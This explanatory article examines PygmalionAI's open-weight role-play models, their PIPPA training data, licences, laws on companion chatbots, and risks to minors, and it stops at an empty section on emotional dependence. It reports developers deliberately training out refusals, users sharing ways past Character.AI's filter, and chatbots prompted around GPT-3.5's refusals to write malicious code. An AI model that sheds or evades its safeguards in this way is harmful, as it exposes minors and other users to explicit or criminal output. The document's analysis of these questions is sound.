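# PygmalionAI and the debate over unrestricted open-weight companion AI

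## What PygmalionAI is and how it grew out of Character.AI

PygmalionAI makes language models for role-play and gives them away. The user describes a character, and the model writes that character's side of the conversation. Volunteers started the project in late 2022, and it has since become a company with its own chat site. Its models are a form of companion AI, which means chatbots that people use for company, romance or role-play with a lasting character rather than for tasks.

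The public argument about companion AI mostly concerns apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where a company runs the chatbot and can restrict it, change it or switch it off. PygmalionAI is a useful case because anyone can download its models and run them at home without such a company, and because its developers say they did not train the models to be safe. Few researchers have studied the project specifically. Most of the evidence about it comes from its own guide, dataset paper and release notes, which are good sources on what the developers did and intended but much weaker on who uses the models.

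### Weights, character cards and who runs the model

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training sets. The makers of an open-weight model publish this file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Training a capable model from scratch costs far more than a volunteer group can pay, so PygmalionAI starts from a base model, a general model that a larger organisation has already trained and published. It then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. The model picks up the habits of that text, so one fine-tuned on role-play writes like the role-players.

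The character comes from outside the model's weights. Users write and swap character cards, files that describe the character a model is to play, often as a picture with the description stored in the image data. The model card for PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion 6B* (the page developers publish to state a model's origin, intended use and limits) gives the layout of the text that the software feeds to the model: a few sentences of persona, the conversation so far, the user's new message, and the character's name followed by a colon. The model continues the text from the colon. For the next reply, the software sends everything again with the new lines added, so the model can use only the parts of the conversation that still fit into the text.

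A hosted service is a site or app whose operator, a company or person, runs the model on its own computers. The operator can log every message, change the model overnight, and run a filter that blocks or replaces certain messages. Local use means running a downloaded model on one's own computer, with no operator involved. PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion Guide and FAQ* lists the graphics memory this took in 2023 as 16 GB for the models with six or seven billion weights and 32 GB for the 13-billion model, which was more than the gaming cards of the time offered. Quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely, need much less.

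For people without such a machine, the guide recommended Agnaistic, a free chat page that required no registration and passed the work to the Kobold Horde, a network of volunteers who lend out their graphics processors. This arrangement fits neither category well, because the model ran on a stranger's computer but no company was responsible for it in the way one is for Character.AI.

An "unfiltered" model can be one without an external filter or one without refusals learned in training. Downloading a model's weights leaves out any external filter but includes learned refusals, because those are part of the weights. PygmalionAI's models come without a filter, and from 2023 the developers also worked to remove the learned refusals.

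### The filter on Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. Users could create and publish characters and chat with those made by others. The service filtered sexual content, and some early users resented the filter.

In its guide, which dates from 21 December 2022 and was edited up to July 2023, PygmalionAI describes its founders as users of the virtual YouTuber and technology boards on the forum 4chan who had been "deprived of freedom by other chatbot services". That sentence doesn't name the services. The link to Character.AI comes from the training data, since the project began collecting its users' Character.AI chats in December 2022.

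The wider campaign against the filter came slightly later. In January 2023 the Character.AI team responded on Reddit to requests for an "NSFW toggle", a switch to allow sexual and other "not safe for work" content. PiunikaWeb (2023) reported that the company ruled out pornographic content "at any point in the future". The company did promise a broader range of characters, such as villains, who should not always be calm and polite. By mid-April a petition for the switch had more than 20,000 signatures. A smaller petition, *Make Character AI filter free* (2023), drew 2,155 signatures for removing the filter altogether, on the grounds that it was too restrictive and held back creativity. Meanwhile, users shared ways to get explicit conversations past the filter.

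PiunikaWeb expected the company to give in eventually, perhaps by selling the switch as part of a subscription. Almost three years later, in January 2026, Character.AI still did not allow NSFW content, according to Android Authority's *Does Character.ai allow NSFW content?* (2026).

Even when they were the same people, the petitioners and PygmalionAI had different aims. The petitioners wanted a switch that Character.AI would control and could later remove, while PygmalionAI wanted downloadable weights, which give no one that control. PygmalionAI also started before the company's refusal in January, so it was not a last resort after the petitions failed.

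### PIPPA, the dataset of exported chats

The project needed role-play data to fine-tune a role-play model, but little was available in a usable form in late 2022, so it asked Character.AI users for their own chats. Tear Gosling and Alpin Dale, two of the project's lead developers, describe the collection in *PIPPA* (2023), which stands for Personal Interaction Pairs between People and AI.

A developer who goes by 0x000011b, or 11b, wrote a userscript, a small program that runs in the browser while a particular site is open. It copied a user's chat logs and the character descriptions from Character.AI. The user then uploaded them to the project's server and could choose there to keep the chats out of the public release, so the public dataset is only a portion of what the project received. The team scanned that portion for names and other personal details and removed or altered what it found.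 Later changes to Character.AI's website broke the script.

Gosling and Dale describe the users' choice both as an opt-out and as explicit permission, but under an opt-out, a user who overlooks the question is treated as having agreed. They acknowledge that they did not exhaustively validate the logs, and that unsuitable material and some personal information may remain in them. The contributors were anonymous, and Gosling and Dale do not report their ages.

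The public dataset holds 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters, totaling 1,049,015 messages. The median conversation has 10 turns and the mean is 40.41. Dividing messages by conversations also gives about 40, so a turn here is one message from either side. The mean is about four times the median, which suggests a few very long chats, and the longest has 11,491 turns.

The data cannot show that the last figure reflects emotional dependence, meaning a reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs that is hard to give up or displaces human contact. Character.AI did not supply the dates of the conversations, so it is unclear whether the longest chat took two weeks or several months. The most common labels on the characters are "Anime", "Fantasy" and "Action", and the sample entry that Gosling and Dale print is a survival game in a frozen wasteland. Many of these chats may be closer to a long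 adventure game than to a relationship. The contributors were volunteers from PygmalionAI's own community, so they are unlikely to represent Character.AI's users in general.

Character.AI's model generated half of every conversation in PIPPA, which is why Gosling and Dale call the dataset partially synthetic. The project trained its alternative to Character.AI partly on this output.

### The models, from Pygmalion-6B to Eleusis

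PygmalionAI called Pygmalion-6B a proof of concept and built it on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter base model from the research group EleutherAI. It fine-tuned the model on 56 MB of dialogue, some real and some partly machine-generated, and ran the final training on four GPUs. Under "Known issues", the developers wrote that they had not played around with the model enough to list any.

The next versions were built on LLaMA, Meta's family of base models, released in early 2023. Neko-Institute-of-Science's *Pygmalion 7B*, a converted copy of one of these versions, lists Meta's LLaMA-7B as its base. The upload history of PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-13b* (2023) shows that 11b released the larger version on 18 May 2023. The project also published Metharme, a line of models that can follow written instructions as well as chat.

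*Introducing Pygmalion-2*, PygmalionAI's release post for its next generation of models, reports that the Metharme models were often reluctant to play certain scenarios, or refused outright. The developers traced this to their training data, part of which OpenAI's models had written. Those models decline some requests, and a model fine-tuned on their output learns to do the same. "Obviously, this had to go," the developers wrote. They removed all the pure role-play data that OpenAI's models had generated, along with several instruction datasets they thought poor. But they kept up to 400,000 instruction examples written by GPT-4 because these made the model noticeably more capable.

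The team replaced them with text written by people. Posts from role-play forums, both explicit and not, made up almost a quarter of the new dataset. The team also added text-adventure transcripts, the older PIPPA logs, stories from a site whose content was mostly explicit, and a little role-play written with Anthropic's Claude. The developers say they were after "soul", and they treat blandness and refusal as symptoms of the same bad data. They may well be right about the engineering. But it also means that they intended Pygmalion-2 to be willing to play any scene, and that this willingness did not simply result from a lack of time or money for safety work.

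Pygmalion-2 came out in September 2023, going by the date on *pygmalion-2-13b* (2023), a listing by Featherless, which hosts open-weight models. It used the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. By then 11b had left for personal reasons, and the core team was Alpin and Tear Gosling, the lead developers, and Tav, the project manager. They thanked SpicyChat, a commercial hosted role-play service, for funding the training and their running costs.

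The same post introduced Mythalion, which the team made with Gryphe, the maker of a popular role-play model called MythoMax. Mythalion is a merge, a new model made by combining the weights of two or more existing ones. Most of its attention layers (the parts that relate words in the text to one another) came from MythoMax, and most of its remaining processing layers came from Pygmalion-2. The project said its testers preferred Mythalion to MythoMax.

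Pygmalion-3 followed more than a year later, on 30 October 2024, according to Featherless' *Pygmalion-3-12B* (2024). On the model card, PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion-3 12B*, the developers apologise for delays and technical problems. They built the model on Nemo, a 12-billion-weight base model from the French company Mistral, and trained it on hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), again including PIPPA and forum role-play. It can take in about 32,000 tokens at once, compared with about 4,000 for Pygmalion-2, so a character can draw on roughly eight times as much of a conversation. PygmalionAI's *Eleusis-12B* presents a sister model, also built on Nemo, that the team intended as a test run but released because testers liked it.

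### Two kinds of warning

The card for Pygmalion-6B opens with a warning in bold that the model is "NOT suitable for use by minors" and will produce X-rated content under certain circumstances. On the card for *Pygmalion-2 13B*, PygmalionAI's developers instead state that they intend the model for fictional writing as entertainment, that any other use is out of scope, and that it therefore "was not fine-tuned to be safe and harmless". They add that it may produce offensive text even when the prompt contains nothing offensive. The cards for Pygmalion-3 and Eleusis repeat the Pygmalion-2 paragraph word for word.

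The later text is more informative about the model. It covers the training data, the chance of unprompted offensive output, and the fact that the answers are often wrong. But unlike the early card, it doesn't mention minors, so a parent or site owner has to work out who should stay away from the model. The scope is also odd. Taken literally, "fictional writing for entertainment" excludes a lonely person talking to the same character every night for comfort, which is one of the uses that most worry critics of companion AI. The card contains no other advice for that person.

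### The project's own site, and its work in 2026

PygmalionAI's users waited so long for an official website that "two more weeks" became a running joke. The site is now online, and its front page has a 2025 copyright notice. On that page, PygmalionAI calls itself "our company" and reports more than 101,200 users, about 3,950 character cards and about 35,000 open chats. It sells subscriptions and, under the heading "Unrestricted Models", offers access to every card "without any restrictions". Users can import and export their cards and back up or delete their data.

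PygmalionAI's front page doesn't list a minimum age. The site may still have one, since such rules usually appear in the terms of service or at sign-up. Still, the page advertises unrestricted models to newcomers and could easily have included the blunt notice from the Pygmalion-6B model card.

The site made PygmalionAI an operator, running the models on computers it controls. It could filter or log chats there if it chose to or if a court ordered it to, but it can't do either for copies running on other people's machines.

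There is little evidence of what the company is doing in 2026, and it suggests more activity on the chat service than on new models. The developers wrote their own software, the *Aphrodite Engine*, to serve models to many users at once. It is now called *Sonar*, and its project page still lists the services it powers, including PygmalionAI's chat platforms and its API, the interface through which other programs can use the models. Since the release of Pygmalion-3, Tear Gosling has uploaded further experiments to a test account, PygTesting, on Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. The latest is dated 1 May, of either 2025 or 2026, and none looks like a finished release.

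Outside interest in the official models seems small. In autumn 2026, the *Pygmalion* page on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hundreds of models, offered only Mythalion, from 2023, which had too few requests to chart. Such counts exclude local use and the quantised copies and merges that other people have made from the weights, so they are a poor measure of how many people still talk to a Pygmalion model.

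## What can still be enforced once the weights are public

Many parties handled Pygmalion-2 13B before anyone chatted with it. Meta trained Llama 2 and published its weights. PygmalionAI fine-tuned them with money from SpicyChat, then merged the result with MythoMax to make Mythalion. Hugging Face stored the files, other users copied them, and commercial hosts sold access. Most of these parties could have imposed a safeguard, but each controlled only its own step.

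### From Llama 2 to a home computer

Meta had the widest choice, because it decided what text to train Llama 2 on and whether to publish the model. It also requires visitors to the page that carries its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* to log in, share contact information and accept the terms before they can download the weights. PygmalionAI's page for Pygmalion-2 13B has no such form, so anyone can get a model built on Llama 2, with role-play training added, without giving Meta their name.

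PygmalionAI chose the fine-tuning data, and its backers could have pressed it to choose differently. Besides SpicyChat, PygmalionAI thanks Arc Compute and an unnamed donor for access to graphics processors. But the 13-billion-parameter model needed only eight high-end processors, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed eight cheaper ones. Pygmalion-3 also took eight of the cheaper kind, with computing support from Hive Digital Technologies, according to PygmalionAI. A group that needs so little hardware can probably rent it or find another donor.

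Hugging Face can delete a model or put it behind a form, as it does for Llama 2, but this only affects future downloads from that page. The user upro has posted a full duplicate of PygmalionAI's 13-billion model, and another account has a copy of PygmalionAI's *Mythalion 13B*, including the original thanks to SpicyChat. Featherless lists *royallab/Pygmalion-2-13b-SuperCOT2*, another merge, made by someone else to improve the model's reasoning. If PygmalionAI wanted to withdraw Pygmalion-2, it could delete its own page and ask Hugging Face to look for the duplicates, but neither could delete the files that people have already downloaded.

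Merges also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a model's behaviour. Mythalion was made partly from MythoMax, which was a blend of many Llama 2 models, so Mythalion's behaviour comes from the choices of many people, most of whom never dealt with PygmalionAI. PygmalionAI later gave Pygmalion-3 a standard prompt format, partly to make it easier for others to merge with their own models.

Whether Pygmalion-3 can run on a home computer depends mostly on memory. The model has about 12 billion weights, which take up 24 GB at the usual two bytes each, more than most home graphics cards hold. In February 2025, a Hugging Face user called Triangle104 posted *Pygmalion-3-12B-Q5_K_S-GGUF*, a quantised copy that uses between five and six bits per weight instead of sixteen. It is a single 8.52 GB file and fits on a gaming card with 12 GB of memory. The same user made a smaller copy, *Pygmalion-3-12B-Q4_K_S-GGUF*,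 with an automatic conversion tool. Its page repeats the warning from PygmalionAI's model card, but someone who receives only the file may never see it.

After that, only the user, or a parent who controls the computer, can enforce limits. Users can write them into a character card or run a separate filter, but they can also remove both.

### What the licences require

PygmalionAI's first well-known model, Pygmalion-6B, has a licence that restricts its use. The model card lists it as CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which was released with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two of the restrictions are directly relevant to companion AI. Users may not exploit or harm minors "in any way", or exploit a group's vulnerabilities, including those due to age or mental characteristics, to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause psychological harm. Neither restriction rules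 out sexual role-play between an adult and a fictional adult, though a service that deliberately cultivated emotional dependence in lonely teenagers would arguably violate both.

The restrictions are meant to apply to everyone who later uses the model. Anyone who shares it, changes it or offers it as a hosted service must include the same limits in their own terms and require their users to comply. The licensor also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this right is close to meaningless for a file on someone's own computer, because the file has no connection to the licensor.

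It is also unclear who would enforce the terms. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell found that the same clauses require a distributor to make the restrictions enforceable but don't require anyone to enforce them. He imagines that a company improves someone else's model and a stranger uses the result to harass him. He didn't know whether he could sue the stranger, or whether the original developer could sue the company for doing nothing, and thought he could argue some of these points both ways. He still thinks licences have some use, because a credible legal threat deters people who can be found and have something to lose. He also sketches a stronger licence that would let the victims of misuse enforce the terms themselves. Either version would be very hard to enforce against an anonymous person chatting at home.

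Llama 2's written terms are stricter. The uses Meta prohibits include child exploitation, content that promotes self-harm, and the illegal distribution of obscene material to minors, including by failing to use legally required age checks. Licensees also must not "allow others to use" the model in these ways. Anyone who passes on a derivative such as Pygmalion-2 must include a copy of the agreement, and if Meta terminates the licence over a breach, the licensee must delete the model and stop using it. OpenRAIL-M has no comparable clause and grants its copyright licence irrevocably.

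So Meta could in principle tell PygmalionAI, SpicyChat or a model merger like Gryphe to delete their copies of its weights. But PygmalionAI openly says it trained Pygmalion-2 on lewd text, and there is no public sign that Meta has objected. Meta may have had no grounds to, since its policy doesn't ban sexual fiction for adults.

With Pygmalion-3, the project moved to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use, and presented this as keeping a promise to its community. Someone who used the model to harm a child could still be breaking the law, but they wouldn't be breaking PygmalionAI's terms. The change mattered for companies, though it may have made little practical difference otherwise because enforcement was already doubtful. A hosted service with a bank account and a legal department has reason to read the licence, and Apache 2.0 contains no terms about minors.

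The release of Pygmalion-7B was a more direct test because PygmalionAI used a technical barrier as well as a legal one. PygmalionAI's upload history dates the release to 29 April 2023. Meta had offered the original LLaMA only to people who applied for it, so PygmalionAI combined its own weights bit by bit with Meta's and published the result. Only someone who already had Meta's weights could reverse the operation and use the model. The original model card sent users to Meta's application form and explained that the arrangement was "due to licensing concerns".

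Others soon did the conversion and posted the finished model. Neko-Institute-of-Science's complete copy was still online in 2026. Runpod, which rents out graphics processors, told its customers that "a kind soul" had already done the work and showed them how to download the result. PygmalionAI had kept to Meta's terms, but that made almost no difference to who could get the model. The conversion requirement was also meant to protect LLaMA's weights, which had leaked within days of Meta's announcement.

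### Google's block on the name

Many early users had no suitable computer, so they ran the models on Google Colab, a partly free service for running code on Google's machines. Google later stopped this. PygmalionAI closed its chat page on Colab and posted a notice saying that Colab had banned "any mention" of its name.

The block was in place by about the summer of 2023, judging by *Helpful Links*, a page that users of the models maintained. The page mentions the block and lists Pygmalion-13B, released in May 2023, but not Pygmalion-2, released that September.

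Google Colab's block on Pygmalion was narrow. According to *Helpful Links*, Colab refused to run code that contained the text "PygmalionAI", but still ran other language models and versions of Pygmalion that Google had not yet banned. The block didn't affect local use. It probably inconvenienced beginners, who lost the easiest free option, but it didn't remove the model from Colab.

The evidence suggests that Google acted more to limit costs than to oppose unfiltered companions. Users later said the models had consumed too many resources. A 2024 version of Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Colab bars free users from working mainly through a web page instead of Colab's own interface, which is how people chatted with Pygmalion. The same rule bans chess training, and paying customers are exempt from it. This isn't proof, because Google doesn't mention PygmalionAI there, but a company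 worried about harmful conversations would be unlikely to permit them for a fee. Microsoft lists one of the project's smallest models, as *pygmalionai-pygmalion-1.3b*, in its catalogue for business customers.

### What operators can do, and whether they do it

A hosted service can enforce rules in ways that a publisher of weights cannot, but it may not do so. The best evidence that involves a Pygmalion model comes from research on cybercrime. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined chatbots that people had set up to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. These included 14 commercial services from underground markets and 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary sites where users build chatbots on top of existing models.

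Two of the 198 projects, both on FlowGPT, ran on Pygmalion-13B, while 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, mostly with prompts written to get around its refusals. Among the tested models without trained refusals, Pygmalion-13B did worse at these tasks than two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, as one would expect from a small model trained to play characters. The study gives little reason to see Pygmalion as a tool for hackers, and it didn't test anything to do with companionship.

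Three of the commercial services depended on OpenAI's Davinci models and stopped working when OpenAI retired those models for everyone in January 2024. OpenAI could do this because the models ran only on its computers. PygmalionAI cannot do the same with Pygmalion-13B because the weights are public.

FlowGPT could have removed the two projects or stopped offering the model. Lin and colleagues criticise it for offering Pygmalion-13B without clear rules for its use. They reported their findings to the site in October 2023 and received no reply. By March 2024, 63 of the 73 malicious projects they had found there were still available. Poe did reply, but 87 of the 125 malicious projects found on Poe were also still available.

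### Whom the laws reach

Lawmakers have mostly written their rules for operators. The clearest example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which defines an operator as anyone who gives people in California access to a platform for talking to companion chatbots. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations.

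Operators must publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis line. If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Because the rule on explicit material is limited to visual material, it doesn't clearly cover an explicit written scene between a text model like Pygmalion and a known minor.

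PygmalionAI's chat site and SpicyChat both appear to fit the definition if Californians use them. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads "operator" as including any entity that deploys such a chatbot, so under that reading a company would be covered even if someone else made the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that some cases will depend on subjective judgements about what counts as a relationship.

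The law doesn't mention weights, model developers or download sites. A lawyer could try to argue that publishing a free chat program amounts to giving access to a platform, but someone who uploads a file can't carry out duties such as reminding users to take breaks or counting crisis referrals for the annual reports that operators owe the state from July 2027. The Kobold Horde is a harder case. Agnaistic, the free chat page that used it, looks like a platform, but it is much less clear that a volunteer who lends a graphics card to strangers is an operator.

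California has kept adding to these rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a bill that would require operators to prevent sexually explicit material for known minors, whereas existing law requires only reasonable measures. The committee's summary also omits the word "visual". The Senate passed the bill 38–0, and it came before an Assembly committee in July 2026. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills in September, including limits on chatbot sessions. Enforcing those limits also requires someone who can end a session.

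The year before, Newsom had vetoed a bill that took a different approach, AB 1064, because he thought it might amount to a total ban on minors using conversational AI. The bill would have allowed companion chatbots for children only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as sexually explicit interaction, a standard Pygmalion-2 could hardly have met.

One California law does apply on the user's own device. It requires app developers to request a signal of the user's age range from the operating system or app store, and treats a developer who receives the signal as knowing the user's age. The law could cover a polished app for running models at home. But a bare weights file isn't an app, and users can modify open-source chat software to ignore the signal.

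Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. In June 2026 its legislature passed a stricter bill, S 9051, which would bar AI companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill needed the governor's signature to become law. Because it bans "offering" a chatbot to minors, it is again aimed at companies with customers.

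The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. Its original text covers anyone who owns, operates or otherwise makes available an AI chatbot to people in the United States. That might include sites that host weights for download, but only if a file of weights counts as a chatbot. The House passed a wider package by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, without the duty of care that senators considered essential, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

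Australia goes furthest in regulating the sites that host models for download. Its industry standard for "designated internet services", in force since December 2024, has a category for platforms that distribute AI models. These platforms must have terms against using the models for the most serious illegal material, such as child sexual abuse material, and must act on breaches. The standard would matter for a model built to produce such material, but it doesn't make ordinary adult role-play models unlawful. It affects hobbyists mainly through the platform's terms.

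Laws on operators may indirectly affect the development of open models. Hosted role-play has helped to pay for PygmalionAI's work, so a law that made hosting more expensive or risky could leave less money for the next model, though it would not affect existing ones.

### Filtering the training data before release

Anyone who has the weights can remove safeguards that a developer trained into them, so some researchers have asked whether a developer could leave the dangerous knowledge out from the start. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training,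 far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

This is encouraging for biological weapons, where the aim is to keep out specialised facts that most users never need, but it transfers poorly to role-play. Even if Meta had removed all sexual text from Llama 2's training data, PygmalionAI would have put it back, because explicit stories and forum posts were part of what it wanted the model to learn. The Pygmalion-2 dataset contained 432 million tokens, and the training settings show four passes through it. The hardest test in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens. The comparison is loose because only some of the Pygmalion-2 data was explicit, but it suggests that a volunteer project can already retrain a model on that scale.

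The ability to write sexual content is also harder to isolate. A model trained on ordinary novels learns about bodies, desire and intimacy, and needs little more to write a sex scene. A narrower filter, such as one that removes sexual content involving children, might work better. PygmalionAI could apply such a filter to its own data without giving up adult role-play, although the Pygmalion-2 release post doesn't mention one. Even then, a model that learns about children and sex separately may be able to combine them.

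Emotional dependence is even harder to address this way, because there is no obvious category of text to remove. Ordinary dialogue is enough to create a character who remembers the user's bad day and is always glad to talk, and most users would consider a model without such dialogue a worse companion.

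## Risks to minors and emotional dependence

Critics of unrestricted companion AI tend to combine three concerns: that children will use models meant for adults, that adults will role-play sexual scenes with fictional children, and that users of any age will become emotionally dependent. These call for different remedies. Age checks, for example, don't stop adults from role-playing with child characters, and banning those characters doesn't address emotional dependence. Nearly all the research is on hosted services, whose users are easier to find, so most conclusions about PygmalionAI's models on home computers are inferences.

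### Minors using adult models

The most quoted figure on teenagers comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The group, which advises US families about technology, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had used AI companions. These teenagers had not necessarily used anything like Pygmalion, because the survey defined companions broadly as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out that this definition could include ChatGPT and Claude. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large.

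Narrower questions produce much lower numbers. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025, 16% of US teenagers said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. These figures are probably better estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for company, but they don't cover sexual content.

In March 2026, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who had used chatbots, 17% said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of these children told a trusted adult. The children judged for themselves what was unsuitable. ChatGPT was by far the most used AI tool in the survey, so many of these incidents may have happened on ordinary assistants.

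There is less direct evidence of minors using adult sites. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses Reddit posts in which teenagers describe relying too much on chatbots. Some of them used Janitor AI, a site known for uncensored role-play. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares forums for parents with forums for teenagers. Romantic and sexual use was the second most discussed kind among the teenagers, who named Character.AI more often than any other service. Such posts are good evidence that this use happens, but not of how common it is, because people with a problem are more likely to post and nobody checks a poster's age.

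*Character Flaws*, a March 2025 report by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, describes agreement among Reddit users of adult chatbots that people under 18 should be kept off platforms with explicit content. These users seem to have been partly protecting themselves. Character.AI had reportedly tightened its moderation after a teenage user died, and adults on Reddit saw minors as a liability. Graphika found no such agreement across the wider set of communities it studied.

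Keeping minors out is also difficult. Robb noted in a presentation that the companion app Nomi sets a minimum age of 18 in its terms but doesn't effectively enforce it.

### Are hosted services safer?

A hosted service can at least filter what its characters write. The best test of how well this works is *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, which Wei, Zhang and Tyson presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They tested 16 popular platforms, including Character.AI, Janitor AI, SpicyChat and Chub AI. On each platform, they picked the 100 most popular characters and 100 others at random, and divided 5,000 questions among the characters in each group. The questions, from an existing safety benchmark, covered 16 kinds of harm, such as fraud, illegal activity and adult content. A separate AI model then judged whether each answer was safe.

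On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten ordinary models given the same questions. The platforms ranged from just under 39% to about 80%, and even the safest did worse than every ordinary model. Wei and colleagues didn't count explicit answers as unsafe when a character was supposed to produce adult content. Characters that were supposed to avoid it failed 46% of the questions in that category, which matters most for minors.

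These results suggest that hosting a companion does not in itself make it safe. Seven of the ten ordinary models were open-weight, so anyone could have run them at home, and they did far better than the hosted platforms. In this test, how a company trained and instructed its model seems to have mattered more than whose computer it ran on. On 13 of the 16 platforms, the popular characters were less safe than the random ones, although the difference was statistically significant on only eight. Operators may therefore have a commercial reason to accept the risk.

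The comparison has some weaknesses. The ordinary models answered as themselves, while the platforms' models were playing characters, some of them villains. A villain who boasts about a robbery may be doing what the user wanted. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and they also acknowledge relying on a single benchmark of isolated questions, which can't show what happens over months of conversation.

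Wei and colleagues didn't test any role-play model running locally, so their results don't show that a local Pygmalion model is safer than these sites. PygmalionAI trained its models for the same purpose as many of the platforms and tried to remove the models' refusals, so its models would probably score closer to the platforms than to the ordinary models. SpicyChat, which helped to pay for Pygmalion-2, had the fourth-highest unsafe rate of the 16. Character.AI, whose filter drove some users away, had the third-lowest. That is only weak evidence that filtering helps, but it fits the view that operators can reduce some risks.

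### Sexual role-play with fictional minors

Graphika also produced the main count of characters representing sexualised minors. Its analysts searched five platforms (Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) for characters active on 31 January 2025. They also studied the most popular posts from eight Reddit forums, along with public Discord servers and archived 4chan threads.

The analysts found more than 10,000 such characters, nearly all on Chub AI, a site for sharing character cards. There, 7,140 chatbots were labelled as sexualised girls, and around 4,000 were labelled as underage and available for explicit or implied abuse scenarios. The two counts may overlap. The analysts found just over 100 on the other four platforms.

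This count of characters doesn't show how many people used them. Graphika's analysts relied on labels, descriptions and user comments, without talking to the characters. Such characters are also easier to find on a site that labels them openly than on one that forbids them, so the gap between Chub AI and the others may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Still, labelling alone can't easily explain a difference of about a hundred to one, and moderation probably accounts for much of it.

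Some of the cards could be downloaded and run on a home computer, and this is the only part of Graphika's count that bears directly on models like Pygmalion. The count does not show how many people used a Pygmalion model this way, but the model would work with the same cards. Some creators also advertised that their characters worked with closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Some Reddit users thought these characters went too far, while contributors to 4chan's technology board showed little concern. PygmalionAI's founders came partly from that board, but it is large and anonymous, so its users' attitudes are not evidence of the founders' views.

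The argument predates Graphika's report. In January 2024, the Fortune investigation *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024) reported more than 500 scenarios of this kind on Chub AI. Chub AI's founder, who goes by Lore, had started the site because Character.AI wouldn't allow certain content, much as PygmalionAI's founders had objected to restrictions on other chatbots. Lore added a paid chat service built on Llama 2 in 2023 and said the site had passed $1 million in annualised revenue. Meta told Fortune that it could revoke licences over such material, but gave no example of doing so.

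Lore compared Chub AI to Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction library that has faced similar complaints for years. The comparison has some force, since both sites host fantasies written by their users and neither needs a real child to produce them. But a chatbot makes the user a participant, because it responds to their requests and writes new scenes for as long as they want, while a reader of fan fiction reads a finished story. Some of the characters Graphika found were based on real people, including a younger version of an actress, so the defence that nobody real is involved doesn't cover every case.

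Jacob Appel, a psychiatrist and ethicist at Mount Sinai, told Fortune that he would be reluctant to regulate chatbots that produce such fiction because they could have "an important protective value for real children". The argument is that some people would use them instead of material made by abusing a child. Paul Bleakley, a criminologist at the University of New Haven who studies online abuse, feared that the chatbots would instead lower a barrier to real abuse.

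The main question is whether the role-play replaces abusive material for people who are already attracted to children, or makes abuse seem more acceptable to them or to others. Both could be true of different users. Neither expert cited a study of chatbot users that could settle the question, and Appel said it was too early for firm conclusions, so the evidence doesn't justify confidence about the net effect in either direction.

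The law on text was uncertain too. Lore considered the site legal because it produced words, not images. Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, thought it would be hard to hold someone liable for acting out fantasies on a home computer with no real people involved, and two other academics agreed. But the US Supreme Court held in Kaplan v. California (1973) that a book without pictures can be obscene.

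Legal change since then has mostly concerned other questions, such as what operators owe to minors who use their chatbots. A judge in a case against Character.AI said she was not prepared to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Her statement makes a free-speech defence less certain for operators, but it doesn't settle what an adult may write with a model at home.

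### Emotional dependence

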